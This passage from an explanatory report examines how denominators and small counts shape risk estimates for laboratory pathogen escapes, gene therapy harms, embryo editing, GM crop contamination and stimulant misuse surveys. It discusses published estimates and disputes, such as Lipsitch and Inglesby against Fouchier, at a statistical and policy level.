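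The largest escape on the list came from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, in 2019. The factory used expired disinfectant while making a *Brucella* vaccine, and 10,528 people became infected. That is 34 times the number of infections in Blacksell and colleagues' main count, which covers laboratory workers and students and excludes Lanzhou. This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large events make up much of the total harm. An accident as large as Lanzhou could not have been predicted from an average of the years before 2019.

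An influenza epidemic that began in 1977 may have been larger still. The virus closely resembled strains from around 1950 that had since disappeared, which is hard to explain if it had been evolving in people or animals in the meantime. Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that humans reintroduced it, and they list it as an accident that infected millions. But they name three possible routes: a deliberate release, an escape from weapons-related or similar research, and a live-vaccine trial that accidentally infected people. Infections from a vaccine trial would still be an accident, but they would be little evidence of how often viruses escape from laboratories, because the right denominator would be the number of live-vaccine trials.

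### From an infected worker to a pandemic

No confirmed laboratory escape has caused a modern pandemic with a new virus, so nobody can estimate that risk by counting. An analyst can instead break the path to a pandemic into steps, estimate the chance of each, and multiply. The best-known attempt followed a controversial experiment by Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. In 2011 he announced that he had altered H5N1 bird flu, which rarely spreads between people, so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, who directed a health security centre in Baltimore, set out the risk of such work in Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. Their chain has four steps:

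1. **A worker becomes infected.** From 2004 to 2010, American select agent laboratories reported four infections at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second-highest of four levels of protection. An average of 292 laboratories operated for seven years, which makes 2,044 laboratory-years. The rate is 4 / 2,044, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
2. **The infection starts uncontrolled spread.** Models of influenza put this chance at 5% to 60%.
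3. **The two chances are multiplied.** The result is roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work.
4. **The pandemic kills people.** If 24% to 38% of 7 billion people catch the virus and 1% to 60% of those die, the toll is between about 17 million and 1.6 billion.

Multiplying the chance by the death toll gives roughly 2,000 to more than a million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Nearly all of these come from an event that would probably never happen at any particular laboratory.

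Like the 2024 calculation, the first step divides mismatched figures, but here the error makes the rate too low instead of too high. The four infections happened at BSL-3, while the 2,044 laboratory-years also include laboratories at levels 2 and 4. There were fewer BSL-3 laboratory-years than that, so the true rate was higher than 0.2%. The rate is also uncertain because of chance. With only four infections, the Poisson interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.5%.

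### Fouchier's objection

Fouchier argued in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015) that figures for ordinary laboratories did not apply to his. His staff handled the virus through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, worked in pairs when handling animals, and were vaccinated against H5N1. After any possible exposure, they would take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine.

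He began with a lower infection rate. About 10,000 people a year had access to select agents, which makes 70,000 person-years over the seven years, and none of the American infections involved a virus. He therefore put the risk of a viral infection below 1 in 70,000 per person-year, then reduced it for each precaution.

| Adjustment | Fouchier divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* |
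|---|---|---|
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | Some reduction is fair, but no data support this number |
| Vaccination | about 3 | The 0.2% rate already reflects vaccination for many pathogens |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The 0.2% rate already reflects prompt treatment, which also requires someone to notice |
| Less virus shed by vaccinated, treated workers | 100 | Probably 5 to 8, if treatment is prompt and the drugs work |
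| Quarantine | 100 | No data support this number, and someone has to notice the exposure |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | This weakens the case for doing the experiments |

Together these adjustments divide the estimated risk by almost 3 million. Fouchier calculated that, among the ten people with access to his laboratory, an infection that then spread to others would happen less than once in 33 billion years. He called the risk negligible, since the Earth is about 5 billion years old.

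### Where the two estimates part

Finding no viral infections does not rule out a rate close to the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace. If μ events are expected, the Poisson formula gives the chance of seeing none as e^(−μ), which falls to 5% when μ is about 3. So after *n* laboratory-years without an event, the true rate could still be as high as 3 / *n*, a "rule of three" that Lipsitch and Inglesby apply. With 2,044 laboratory-years, the upper limit is 0.15% per laboratory-year. Only some of those laboratories worked with viruses, so the real limit is higher. Viruses had also infected workers at high-containment laboratories in several other countries.

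His use of person-years is also a problem, because someone approved to enter a laboratory may work there every day or hardly ever visit. According to the reply, a better figure comes from the laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of actual BSL-3 work, or about 1% per working year of 2,000 hours. The four select agent infections in 70,000 person-years give a rate of 0.006% per year, more than 150 times lower. Three infections are too few for a precise rate, but even the lower end of the Poisson interval is about 0.2% per working year.

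The biggest gap comes from multiplying the precautions together as though each one worked independently. Antiviral drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, the two together can't cut the overall risk by more than a factor of ten, however good they are. Fouchier thought an exposure was unlikely to go unnoticed in his laboratory, because staff and electronic systems monitored the equipment. But in the NIH incident reports that Klotz studied, neither the worker nor the facility knew how eight of 11 infections had happened.

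All the precautions also fail at once if the virus leaves the building. In three incidents in 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out samples of anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and H5N1 that they mistakenly believed were harmless. The recipients had not prepared for those pathogens.

*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simulated a laboratory with 20 workers in a community of 1,000 people, where one worker caught a virus like the original strain of the COVID-19 virus. Without routine testing, 42% of the simulations produced an outbreak of at least 50 people. Testing workers five times a week reduced this to between 12% and 19%, depending on how accurate the tests were and how quickly infected people isolated, which cut the risk by a factor of two to four. The comparison is not exact,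 because quarantine after a known exposure starts earlier than isolation after a positive test, and the simulated workers were unvaccinated. Still, a 100-fold reduction in risk looks very optimistic for any precaution that must first detect the infection.

Fouchier has a stronger argument when he says that an average laboratory is a poor guide to an unusually careful one. The four infections in the first step were all bacterial, and Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that an assessment should make some allowance for better equipment. Even without his round factors of 10, 100 and 100, Fouchier's arithmetic gives one event in about 330,000 years. But that figure depends on the low starting rate per approved person and on the assumption that vaccines and drugs will work against a strain nobody has made yet.

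They also disagreed about how dangerous the virus was to people. Fouchier argued that a strain adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in humans, and that H5N1's fatality rate of about 60% was inflated because doctors miss mild cases. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that there was little evidence of many missed cases, though they considered the question unsettled. They added that health officials were using mutations from the ferret experiments to judge which natural viruses threatened people. If such mutations make a virus less dangerous to humans, the experiments carry less risk but could also lead officials to watch the wrong strains. Fouchier had already argued that ferrets are still useful for learning how airborne spread works in general. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't justify using the results to predict which virus will cause the next pandemic.

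Influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, and he also considered a natural one orders of magnitude more likely than one from a laboratory. That is clearly true under his own estimate. Under the estimate in the 2014 paper, 14 laboratories doing this work would cause a pandemic about once every 70 to 700 years. A natural pandemic would still be more likely, but perhaps by no more than a factor of two or three.

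### Klotz's estimates and the limits of the data

Lynn Klotz, a physical biochemist who has worked on the problem for over a decade, asks how the risk builds up across laboratories and years. If each laboratory has a yearly chance *p* of releasing a virus into the community, the chance of at least one release in *n* laboratory-years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Klotz identified 14 laboratories, so five years of work makes 70 laboratory-years. With *p* at about 0.25%, the formula gives a 16% chance of a release. He puts the chance that a release would seed a pandemic at about 15%, a compromise between a mathematical model that gave 20% and a simulation that gave 5% to 15%. Multiplying the two gives about a 2.4% chance of such a pandemic over five years. Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* reports his figure as 2.37%.

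Per laboratory-year this is about 0.03%, well inside the range of 0.01% to 0.1% from 2014. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates rely on American accident reports from the same programme and on similar models of spread. Klotz's figures have also varied with his data. In 2012 he estimated a 50% chance of an escape within five and a half years, a figure he now considers out of date. A release rate based on the NIH reports would be five to ten times higher than one based on the select agent data.

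He doubts that better buildings would help much, because human error causes most incidents. By his count, it caused 79% of the incidents reported to the select agent programme from 2009 to 2015, and 67% of those reported to the NIH from 2004 to 2017. These percentages show how incidents begin, but not how often a good safety cabinet stops a mistake from infecting anyone. An analyst would need to compare similar mistakes in laboratories with different equipment to find that out.

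The US government commissioned its own assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. According to Undark, the 2016 report estimated that American influenza and coronavirus laboratories would have an accidental infection every 3 to 8.5 years, and that each infection would have about a 1 in 250 chance of leading to a pandemic. That works out at one pandemic every 750 to 2,100 years for all those laboratories combined.

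Gryphon's analysts had little confidence in such absolute figures. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that the United States had neither a complete record of laboratory incidents nor a count of its high-containment laboratories. The firm had found only one set of human error rates measured in biological laboratories, so it borrowed most of its rates from aerospace and nuclear power. It could tell which kinds of experiment were riskier than others, but could not reliably estimate how risky each one was. Ritterson and Casagrande proposed spending $5 million a year, about 0.1% of the infectious disease institute's budget, on research and incident tracking to fill these gaps.

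## Choosing the denominator: genetic engineering in patients, embryos and crops

A laboratory-year is a reasonable denominator for pathogen research, but parents whose sick child has been offered gene therapy need to know what share of treated children were harmed. Someone worried about embryo editing would count embryos or births, and a grain importer would count shipments. Genetic engineering covers all of these activities, and it has no single accident rate because a patient's death can't meaningfully be added to a shipment of the wrong rice, or treated children to hectares of crops.

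### How gene therapy has harmed patients

Gene therapy treats a disease by adding, repairing or switching off genes in a patient's cells. Doctors usually deliver the new gene with a vector, a virus stripped of its harmful genes. Most of the serious harm has come from cancer, liver injury or immune reactions to the virus.

The immune system can react to a large dose of vector as if it were a massive infection. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, was the 18th patient in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The trial's director had a financial stake in a related company. In September 1999, researchers infused the vector, a modified cold virus, into the artery that supplied Gelsinger's liver. Inflammation spread through his body, his organs failed, and he died four days later.

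A vector that inserts its gene into the patient's own DNA can cause cancer. Vectors carry a promoter, a stretch of DNA that switches the new gene on. If the promoter lands beside a gene that controls growth, it may switch that gene on too. The cell multiplies, its descendants pick up further mutations, and years later one of them may become cancerous. This happened in the early trials for X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency, a disease that leaves boys almost without an immune system. Doctors in Paris and London treated 20 boys from 1999 onwards, and most of them gained a working immune system. But five developed leukaemia two to six years after treatment, and one of the five died.

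Liver injury is mainly a problem with adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small virus that doctors can infuse into a vein to reach muscles or nerves. Reaching enough cells may take a hundred trillion virus particles per kilogram of body weight, and many of them end up in the liver. Four of the 24 boys who received AT132, an experimental treatment for a fatal muscle disease, died after their livers failed. Three had received the higher of two doses. The developer, Astellas, resumed the trial at the lower dose, but the trial stopped again after the fourth boy died in 2021.

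A more recent death fits none of these patterns. In September 2025 the American company Capsida gave CAP-002, a treatment for a rare brain disorder, to its first patient, a three-year-old girl. She died of brain swelling about 65 hours later. *又一例女童基因治疗致死案被披露* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes the investigation. Capsida had altered the shell of the virus that carries the treatment so that it could cross from the blood into the brain, and the autopsy found damage to the walls of small blood vessels. Monkeys had tolerated about twice her dose, but researchers had examined them only months later. When they repeated the experiment with a higher dose and different preventive drugs, and examined the brains after three days, they found swelling, and one monkey died. Because they changed several conditions at once, they can't tell which change exposed the danger.

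### Events over patients treated

| Treatment | Harm | Harmed / treated | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelsinger's trial | Fatal immune reaction | 1 / 18 | 5.6% | 0.1% to 27% |
| Early X-linked immunodeficiency trials | Leukaemia | 5 / 20 | 25% | 9% to 49% |
| Skysona trials | Blood cancer | 10 / 67 | 15% | 7% to 26% |
| AT132 | Death after liver failure | 4 / 24 | 17% | 5% to 37% |
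| Elevidys, to mid-2025 | Death from liver failure | 2 / about 900 | 0.2% | 0.03% to 0.8% |
| Nex-z, to late 2025 | Death, cause disputed | 1 / about 450 | 0.2% | 0.01% to 1.2% |
| Zolgensma, to late 2026 | Tumour with vector DNA in a cancer gene | 2 / about 6,000 | 0.03% | 0.004% to 0.12% |

The intervals use the binomial distribution instead of the Poisson because each patient can count only once and some of the rates are high. CAP-002 would have a rate of 100%, with an interval from 2.5% to 100%.

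Averaging these rows would not give a rate for gene therapy, because the treatments were included in the table because something went wrong with them. Many others have no such deaths or cancers on record. The number of trials is also a poor denominator. The SCGE Consortium's *Gene Therapy Clinical Trials*, a public database, listed 402 trials in September 2026, but one trial may treat a single child and another several hundred adults.

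Elevidys is an AAV treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. Its two deaths were in March and June 2025, according to BioSpace's *FDA Imposes Boxed Warning, Narrows Patient Pool for Sarepta's Duchenne Gene Therapy*. Both patients could no longer walk. Only a minority of those treated were unable to walk, so the risk for that group was several times the 0.2% in the table. Boys who can't walk tend to be older and heavier, so they receive more virus in total when the dose is based on weight.

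The count also depends on where the assessor draws the boundary of the technology. In July 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) reported three fatal liver failures after treatments from Sarepta, the maker of Elevidys, that use the same type of AAV. Only two of the patients had received Elevidys. In November, the FDA (2025) restricted Elevidys to patients who can walk and required a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind. The count for Elevidys was still two in March 2026, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *A Boxed Warning for a Muscular Dystrophy Gene Therapy* (2026).

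### When a death counts against the treatment

Intellia's nex-z edits a gene in the liver to treat a heart and nerve disease, and is delivered in fatty particles instead of a virus. In October 2025 the FDA halted two trials after a man in his 80s developed severe liver injury, and he later died. Fierce Biotech's *FDA fully releases clinical hold on Intellia CRISPR gene therapy trials* states that the liver problem led to his death. Clinical Trials Arena's *Intellia Therapeutics to resume dosing of gene therapy in Phase III trial* reports that Intellia's chief executive blamed sepsis from a perforated ulcer. The FDA had let both trials resume by March 2026, with closer liver monitoring and stricter limits on who could join.

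Accepting Intellia's explanation reduces the count from one to zero, but the upper limit of the interval falls only from 1.2% to 0.8%. The denominator also matters, because dividing by enrolled patients would include people who had never received the drug. More than 650 people had enrolled in the larger trial, but Oligonucleotide Therapeutics Society's *Phase 3 Trials of Intellia's Nex-z CRISPR Therapy Resume* reports that just over 450 had received nex-z across both trials.

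People can agree on what caused a death and still disagree about whether to count it. A patient died in a trial of BEAM-101, another gene-editing treatment, and the company blamed the drugs that prepare the body for the edited cells, according to *CRISPR-Cas editing technologies for viral-mediated gene therapies of human diseases*. An engineer comparing editing methods could reasonably leave that death out, but a patient deciding whether to have the treatment should include it, because the treatment requires those drugs.

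Even a death that clearly counts may go unreported. In March 2025 a six-year-old girl in Shanghai died a week after researchers tried to edit a gene in her brain. The team's paper in *Nature* the following February left out her death and warning signs from animal tests, according to 虎嗅网's *FDA放行、猴实验过关，3岁发育迟缓女童基因治疗65小时后离世* (2026). Journalists exposed the omission in July 2026. A city inquiry dismissed two researchers and found failures in safety reporting and hospital review, according to EconoTimes' *Shanghai Inquiry Dismisses Two Researchers After Child Dies Following Gene Therapy* (2026). An assessor who relied on the *Nature* paper in the spring of 2026 would have recorded one patient treated and no deaths.

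### Time as part of the denominator

Skysona treats cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys boys' brains. Doctors remove a boy's blood stem cells, use a virus to insert a working gene, and return the cells. When the FDA approved Skysona in 2022, three of the 67 boys (4%) in its trials had developed blood cancer (FDA, 2025). BioPharma Dive reported seven cases in October 2024. By July 2025 there were ten (15%), and one boy had died from the treatment for his cancer.

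The group of 67 boys stayed the same and Skysona didn't become more dangerous, but the cancers took between 14 months and ten years to appear. Ten out of 67 is therefore the share diagnosed so far, and it may rise. A better denominator is patient-years, the total time doctors have followed the patients. But patient-years can still mislead if the danger changes over time. A thousand boys followed for one year provide as many patient-years as a hundred followed for ten, but few of the late cancers would have appeared in that one year.

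The FDA now limits Skysona to boys without a matched stem-cell donor. For those boys a 15% risk of blood cancer may still be worth taking, since the untreated disease is usually fatal.

Zolgensma, an AAV treatment for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy, has a far larger denominator but a shorter history. More than 6,000 people have had the treatment. Gardner (2026), in *Novartis reveals cancer cases possibly linked to gene therapy Zolgensma*, reports that its maker, Novartis, disclosed nine cancer cases in November 2026. Toni Cathomen, who directs a gene therapy institute in Freiburg, warns in *Novartis meldet Tumorfälle nach Gentherapie Zolgensma* (2026) that dividing nine by 6,000 doesn't give a reliable estimate of the risk, because some of the tumours may have other causes, doctors have followed the children for different lengths of time, and laboratories haven't fully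 analysed all the tumours.

A rough calculation supports the first point. In countries with good records, about 200 in every million children under five develop cancer each year. Doctors who followed 6,000 children of that age for an average of four years would therefore expect about five cancers without gene therapy. Nine is not much higher, given how much small counts vary.

The molecular evidence is more worrying than the count. AAV mostly stays outside the chromosomes, but laboratories found Zolgensma's promoter in or beside the gene *GLI1* in two of the tumours. *GLI1* can cause cancer when overactive. FDA's *MedWatch Alert* (2026) treats these as confirmed cases of cancer caused by DNA insertion, and mentions two similar cases in trials of other AAV treatments. So Zolgensma can cause cancer, but nobody yet knows how often. It has been on the market only since 2019, and Skysona's cancers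 took up to ten years to appear.

Doctors can also find more possible harms by looking harder. In August 2026 the FDA halted trials of RGX-121, an AAV treatment for Hunter syndrome, after scans found masses on the spines of five patients treated three to six years earlier. None of the five had symptoms, and the company called the masses "likely" benign, according to Alvarado (2026), in *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy*. Without the scans, these masses would not have been counted.

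### The same cancers per patient and per product

An assessor who wants one figure for blood cancer after treatments that insert a gene into blood stem cells could calculate the share of products affected. *Advances in gene transfer technologies* names five approved products of this kind: Skysona, Zynteglo, Lyfgenia, Libmeldy and Strimvelis. At least three have had a patient with blood cancer. Ten patients developed it after Skysona, a child developed leukaemia after Strimvelis, and the safety information from Lyfgenia's maker, Genetix (2025), includes a trial patient with a bone-marrow cancer. The rate is therefore at least 3 / 5, or 60% of products.

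That figure would badly mislead a patient who read it as a personal risk. It gives the ten cases after Skysona the same weight as the single case after Strimvelis, and it includes cancers whether or not the inserted gene caused them. Lyfgenia, for example, treats sickle cell disease, which itself raises the risk of blood cancer.

The per-product rate also makes widely used products look more dangerous. The chance of at least one case grows with the number of patients, just as Klotz's chance of at least one release grows with the number of laboratory-years. If each patient has a 0.1% chance of developing cancer, a product with 50 patients has about a 5% chance of at least one case. A product with 2,000 patients has an 86% chance, even though the risk to each patient is the same.

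Pooling the patients has the opposite fault, because it would hide the most dangerous product among safer or newer ones. By December 2025, Genetix had treated 115 people with Zynteglo and Lyfgenia since the two products were approved (Genetix, 2025). Adding the 67 boys treated with Skysona makes 182 patients. If none of the 115 had developed blood cancer, the pooled rate would be 10 / 182, or 5.5%, which is about a third of the rate in the Skysona trials.

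The per-product figure, at least three of five earlier products with a cancer case, is useful to a regulator deciding whether the next such product needs long-term cancer monitoring. A family choosing a treatment needs the rate per patient for that product, over a stated number of years.

### Edited embryos

Most gene therapy changes only the patient, but editing an embryo can change every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit the edit. In 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV. He used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on their embryos to disable *CCR5*, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Some people are born without a working copy of the gene and resist most strains of the virus.

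The babies had little to gain from the editing, because clinics can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm. He Jiankui also did not reproduce the natural mutation, and one of the twin girls kept a normal copy of the gene.

His university and China's health authorities said they had not known about the births. In November 2018 *MIT Technology Review* found the project in a Chinese registry of clinical trials. The Associated Press reported the twins' birth within hours, and He defended the work at a conference in Hong Kong that week. In December 2019, after a third child had been born, a court in Shenzhen found that he and two colleagues had forged ethical approval and practised medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan.

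He Jiankui said his team edited 16 of 22 embryos and used 11 in six attempts at pregnancy before the twin pregnancy. An assessor could therefore divide by embryos, attempts or births. If all three children are healthy, which no outside doctor has publicly confirmed, the rate of harm per birth is 0 / 3. The upper limit of the 95% interval is 71%, so three healthy children would be almost no evidence of safety. The rate of misuse per birth is 100%, because all three known births came from work that broke the rules, but that figure only reflects the fact that nobody was doing it legally.

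Editing embryos in the laboratory, with no pregnancy, gives a more useful measurement because researchers can count damage per embryo before any child is at risk. In 2020 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University cut a gene in human embryos and found that the cells often lost a large part or all of the chromosome carrying that gene.

In 2025, several American start-ups announced plans to edit embryos. Preventive raised about $30 million and said it would study safety before attempting a pregnancy. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio also want to develop the technique. None had announced a pregnancy by the end of the year. US law stops the FDA from considering an application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so a company that wants to move quickly might look for a country with looser rules, which would also make the births harder to count.

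### Gene therapy outside medicine

A few people have injected themselves with home-made or unapproved gene therapies. In 2017 Josiah Zayner, a former NASA researcher who sold genetic engineering kits, injected his arm at a conference with CRISPR material meant to increase muscle growth. The next year Aaron Traywick, who ran a small biotechnology company, injected himself on stage with an untested herpes treatment. He drowned in a flotation tank about twelve weeks later, and investigators did not link his death to the injection. The FDA had already warned that selling gene therapy kits for self-treatment was illegal. Others have paid clinics abroad for treatments that are supposed to slow ageing.

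This is misuse by the definition used here, because the people involved knowingly go beyond medical limits. Nobody knows how many have done it. The well-known cases involve people who wanted publicity, while someone who falls ill after a private injection may never tell a doctor the cause. Both the count and the denominator are unknown, and neither can be calculated.

The lack of known disasters isn't very reassuring either. Bare DNA injected into muscle enters few cells, so many home-made treatments probably do nothing, and a safe record for them would be a poor guide to the risks of treatments that work.

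### Modified crops in the wrong place

The fullest list of crop incidents is a register set up by GeneWatch UK and Greenpeace, campaign groups critical of the technology. It records cases in which genetically modified (GM) organisms turned up where they should not have been. *The GM Contamination Register* (Price and Cotter, 2014) counts 396 incidents in 63 countries from 1997 to 2013. Price and Cotter disclose that they work for organisations that oppose releasing GM crops. However, the register has fairly strict entry rules. It requires an accredited DNA test, an official source or a reputable news report, and removes cases that later evidence puts in doubt.

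An incident is one GM variety found in one country in one year, however many shipments contained it. Counting every European food alert separately would raise the total from 396 to 736. Even a long-running event can count as only a few incidents. The Swiss company Syngenta unknowingly sold maize seed containing an unauthorised variety, Bt10, for four years, but this produced only four entries, mainly because the European Commission reported for the whole EU at once.

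Incidents involving GM crops do not closely track the area planted, which is the obvious denominator. Farmers planted roughly 1.6 billion hectares of GM crops between 1996 and 2013, or about 4 million hectares for each recorded incident. A third of the incidents involved rice, though no country grew GM rice commercially. Nearly all of the rice incidents came from two varieties that had escaped while still in development. GM cotton covered 90% of American cotton land in 2013 but accounted for less than 4% of incidents.

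The number of incidents a country reports tracks its testing more closely than its planting. Germany, the United States, France and Britain reported the most incidents, while the largest growers were the United States, Brazil, Argentina and Canada. European countries test imports and publish the results. The number of shipments tested would be a better denominator for GM material in imported food, and the number of field trials would be better for escapes from experiments.

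Most of these incidents are breaches of rules, and Price and Cotter do not cover their effects on health. StarLink maize was approved only as animal feed because regulators could not rule out that its added protein caused allergies. In 2000 campaigners found it in American food, a clear loss of control, and it was soon found in six other countries. Some people reported allergic reactions, but no injury was confirmed. American health officials tested blood from a number of these people and found no sign that the StarLink protein was responsible, although the test could not exclude it completely.

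LibertyLink rice is an even purer case of a regulatory breach. Bayer stopped developing one herbicide-resistant variety, LLRICE601, in 2001. In August 2006 it turned up in the previous year's American harvest, and 28 countries had found it by December. Bayer never identified how it got there and called the contamination "an act of God". The company later agreed to pay American farmers up to $750 million for lost sales. US regulators approved the variety by the end of 2006. An assessor should count the case as a serious failure of containment, because an abandoned experimental variety reached much of the world, but it adds nothing to a count of illnesses.

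Some escapes could matter for the environment even if nobody falls ill. Herbicide-resistant grass from a trial in Oregon established itself up to 3.8 kilometres away and bred with another grass, and it may be impossible to remove. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no sign that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones.

### What scientists feared in 1975

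The inventors of genetic engineering worried about accidents before any had happened. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer genes from person to person. Berg postponed the experiment, and in 1974 he and other leading scientists called for a pause in the riskiest work.

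About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger, to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, and to put off the most hazardous experiments. The NIH issued binding rules for the research it funded in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as no evidence of harm appeared.

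Half a century later, no bacterium carrying recombinant DNA is known to have caused an epidemic. Laboratories worldwide use such bacteria every day, and factories grow them by the tonne to make insulin. Nobody has counted the experiments, but the denominator must be enormous, so the fear looks badly exaggerated for ordinary work with weakened strains. Klotz did, however, find 11 infections of individual workers in the NIH's incident reports.

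The good record also reflects the precautions scientists took. It covers the experiments they went on to do, mostly with harmless strains, and not the ones they put off. Fouchier's bird flu work aimed to make a dangerous virus spread through the air, so millions of safe experiments with *E. coli* are little guide to its risk.

Foreign DNA did eventually cause cancer, first among the boys treated for immunodeficiency and later among those given Skysona. Doctors had deliberately put the DNA into the boys' cells; it had not spread through the population.

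## Using surveys and device reports: drugs, stimulation and implants for the brain

Drug misuse and enhancement only partly overlap, although people often treat a count of misuse as a count of enhancement. A student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who takes Ritalin as prescribed is receiving treatment. A flatmate who borrows a pill to revise for an exam is using it for enhancement, and also misusing it, since nobody prescribed it to them. Taking the same pill to stay awake at a party would be misuse but not enhancement. Drinking coffee before the exam would count as enhancement, but nobody would be misusing a drug.

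The flatmate probably won't fall ill, and certainly won't file an incident report. To find out how common this behaviour is, researchers have to ask people who had no problem as well as those who did. A survey can reach both groups, so it provides both the number of events and the denominator. But surveys are poor at finding rare harms. If a drug killed one user in 100,000, a survey of 60,000 people would probably miss it, and anyone who had died couldn't respond.

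### How many people misuse stimulants

The National Survey on Drug Use and Health, run by the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), covers people aged 12 or older. SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (2026) estimates that 3.9 million Americans, or 1.4% of that age group, misused prescription stimulants in 2025. SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) shows almost no change in that share since 2021, although misuse fell among people aged 18 to 25. Filter's *SAMHSA Reframes National Drug Use Survey, Leaves Fentanyl Problem Intact* reports that the 2025 results come from 60,447 interviews. With a sample that large, chance error is about 0.1 percentage points either way, or slightly more because of how the survey selects households.

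The survey counts as misuse any use that a doctor did not direct, including taking more of one's own medicine than prescribed. About a third of those who misused prescription stimulants also used cocaine or methamphetamine that year, which suggests that many of them had aims beyond better marks. *Stimulant abuse by students in the USA*, from the German bioethics centre DRZE, notes that few studies separate students who want to work better from those who take the drugs for pleasure.

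The rate is much higher when only people who use the drugs are counted. HealthDay (2025) reports a study of American adults aged 18 to 64 who used prescription stimulants. A quarter of them misused the drugs, and nearly a tenth had a stimulant use disorder. A health minister might want the 1.4% figure, but a doctor about to write a prescription should give more weight to the one-quarter figure, even if some of those people had no prescription of their own.

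Results from the Global Drug Survey, an anonymous online questionnaire, are much more alarming. Larissa Maier, a psychologist at the University of California, San Francisco, led a 2018 analysis of respondents in 15 countries. The share who had used stimulants without medical need in the past year to improve their mental performance rose from 5% in 2015 to 14% in 2017, according to Scientific American's *Use of “Smart Drugs” on the Rise*. In Britain it rose from 5% to 23%, and in the United States from 20% to nearly 30%.

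These respondents chose to take a survey about drugs, and Maier acknowledged that they were more likely than most people to be interested in drugs. She thought the findings were robust because studies of the general population showed similar rates. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the American government survey, which found that only 3.3% of people in 2025 had misused any stimulant, including cocaine and methamphetamine, for any reason.

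The rise is also doubtful. The number of respondents fell from 79,640 to 29,758, and the 2017 questionnaire asked about sedatives as well as stimulants. Suppose 30% of drug enthusiasts use stimulants to study or work, compared with 2% of everyone else. If enthusiasts went from 10% of respondents to 43%, the overall figure would rise from about 5% to 14% without anybody changing their habits.

Maier's team suggested that more ADHD diagnoses were making the drugs easier to get, which is consistent with nearly half of the users having obtained them from friends. But more prescriptions don't inevitably lead to more misuse. *Current Medical Use of Rx Stimulants for ADHD Up in Teens* (2025) reports from a study of 259,623 school students that American teenagers' medical use of stimulants for ADHD rose between 2005 and 2023 while their non-medical use fell.

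### Getting people to admit it

Some people lie about drug use even on an anonymous form. *Use of illicit and prescription drugs for cognitive or mood enhancement* (Franke, Bagusat and colleagues, 2013) used a method called randomised response to try to get around this. The researchers asked German-speaking surgeons at conferences to think of a birthday, such as their mother's. If it fell in the first ten days of a month, the surgeon answered a harmless question, whether the birthday was in the first half of the year. Otherwise the surgeon answered whether they had ever taken drugs without medical need to improve their thinking. The researchers saw only "yes" or "no" and could not tell which question anyone had answered.

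They could still work out the total. About 32.9% of people have a birthday that leads to the harmless question, and 49.6% of those should answer "yes", which makes 16.3% of all the surgeons. In fact 328 of 1,105 said "yes", or 29.7%. The extra "yes" answers must have come from the 67.1% who got the question about drugs:

(0.2968 − 0.1630) / 0.6715 = 0.199

The estimate is therefore 19.9%. When the same questionnaire asked directly, only 8.9% of surgeons admitted it.

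The method works only if people follow the instructions. Anyone who ticks a box at random says "yes" half the time, which pushes the estimate up. If the true figure were 8.9%, about 27% of the surgeons would have had to answer at random to produce 19.9%. That share seems high, but it would also explain the gap for antidepressants taken to improve mood, where the direct question gave 2.4% and randomised response gave 15.1%. The direct answers are probably too low, but the randomised-response estimates could easily be too high. Both count anyone who had ever used the drugs for these purposes, so they don't show how many surgeons use them regularly. Only 3.0% admitted to using drugs for enhancement in the past year.

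Small changes in wording can also change survey estimates. Dietz, Iberl and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence Estimates for Pharmacological Neuroenhancement in Austrian University Students*, used randomised response with two versions of a question about drugs for studying. The estimate was 14.9% when the question's examples included caffeine tablets and 9.0% when they didn't.

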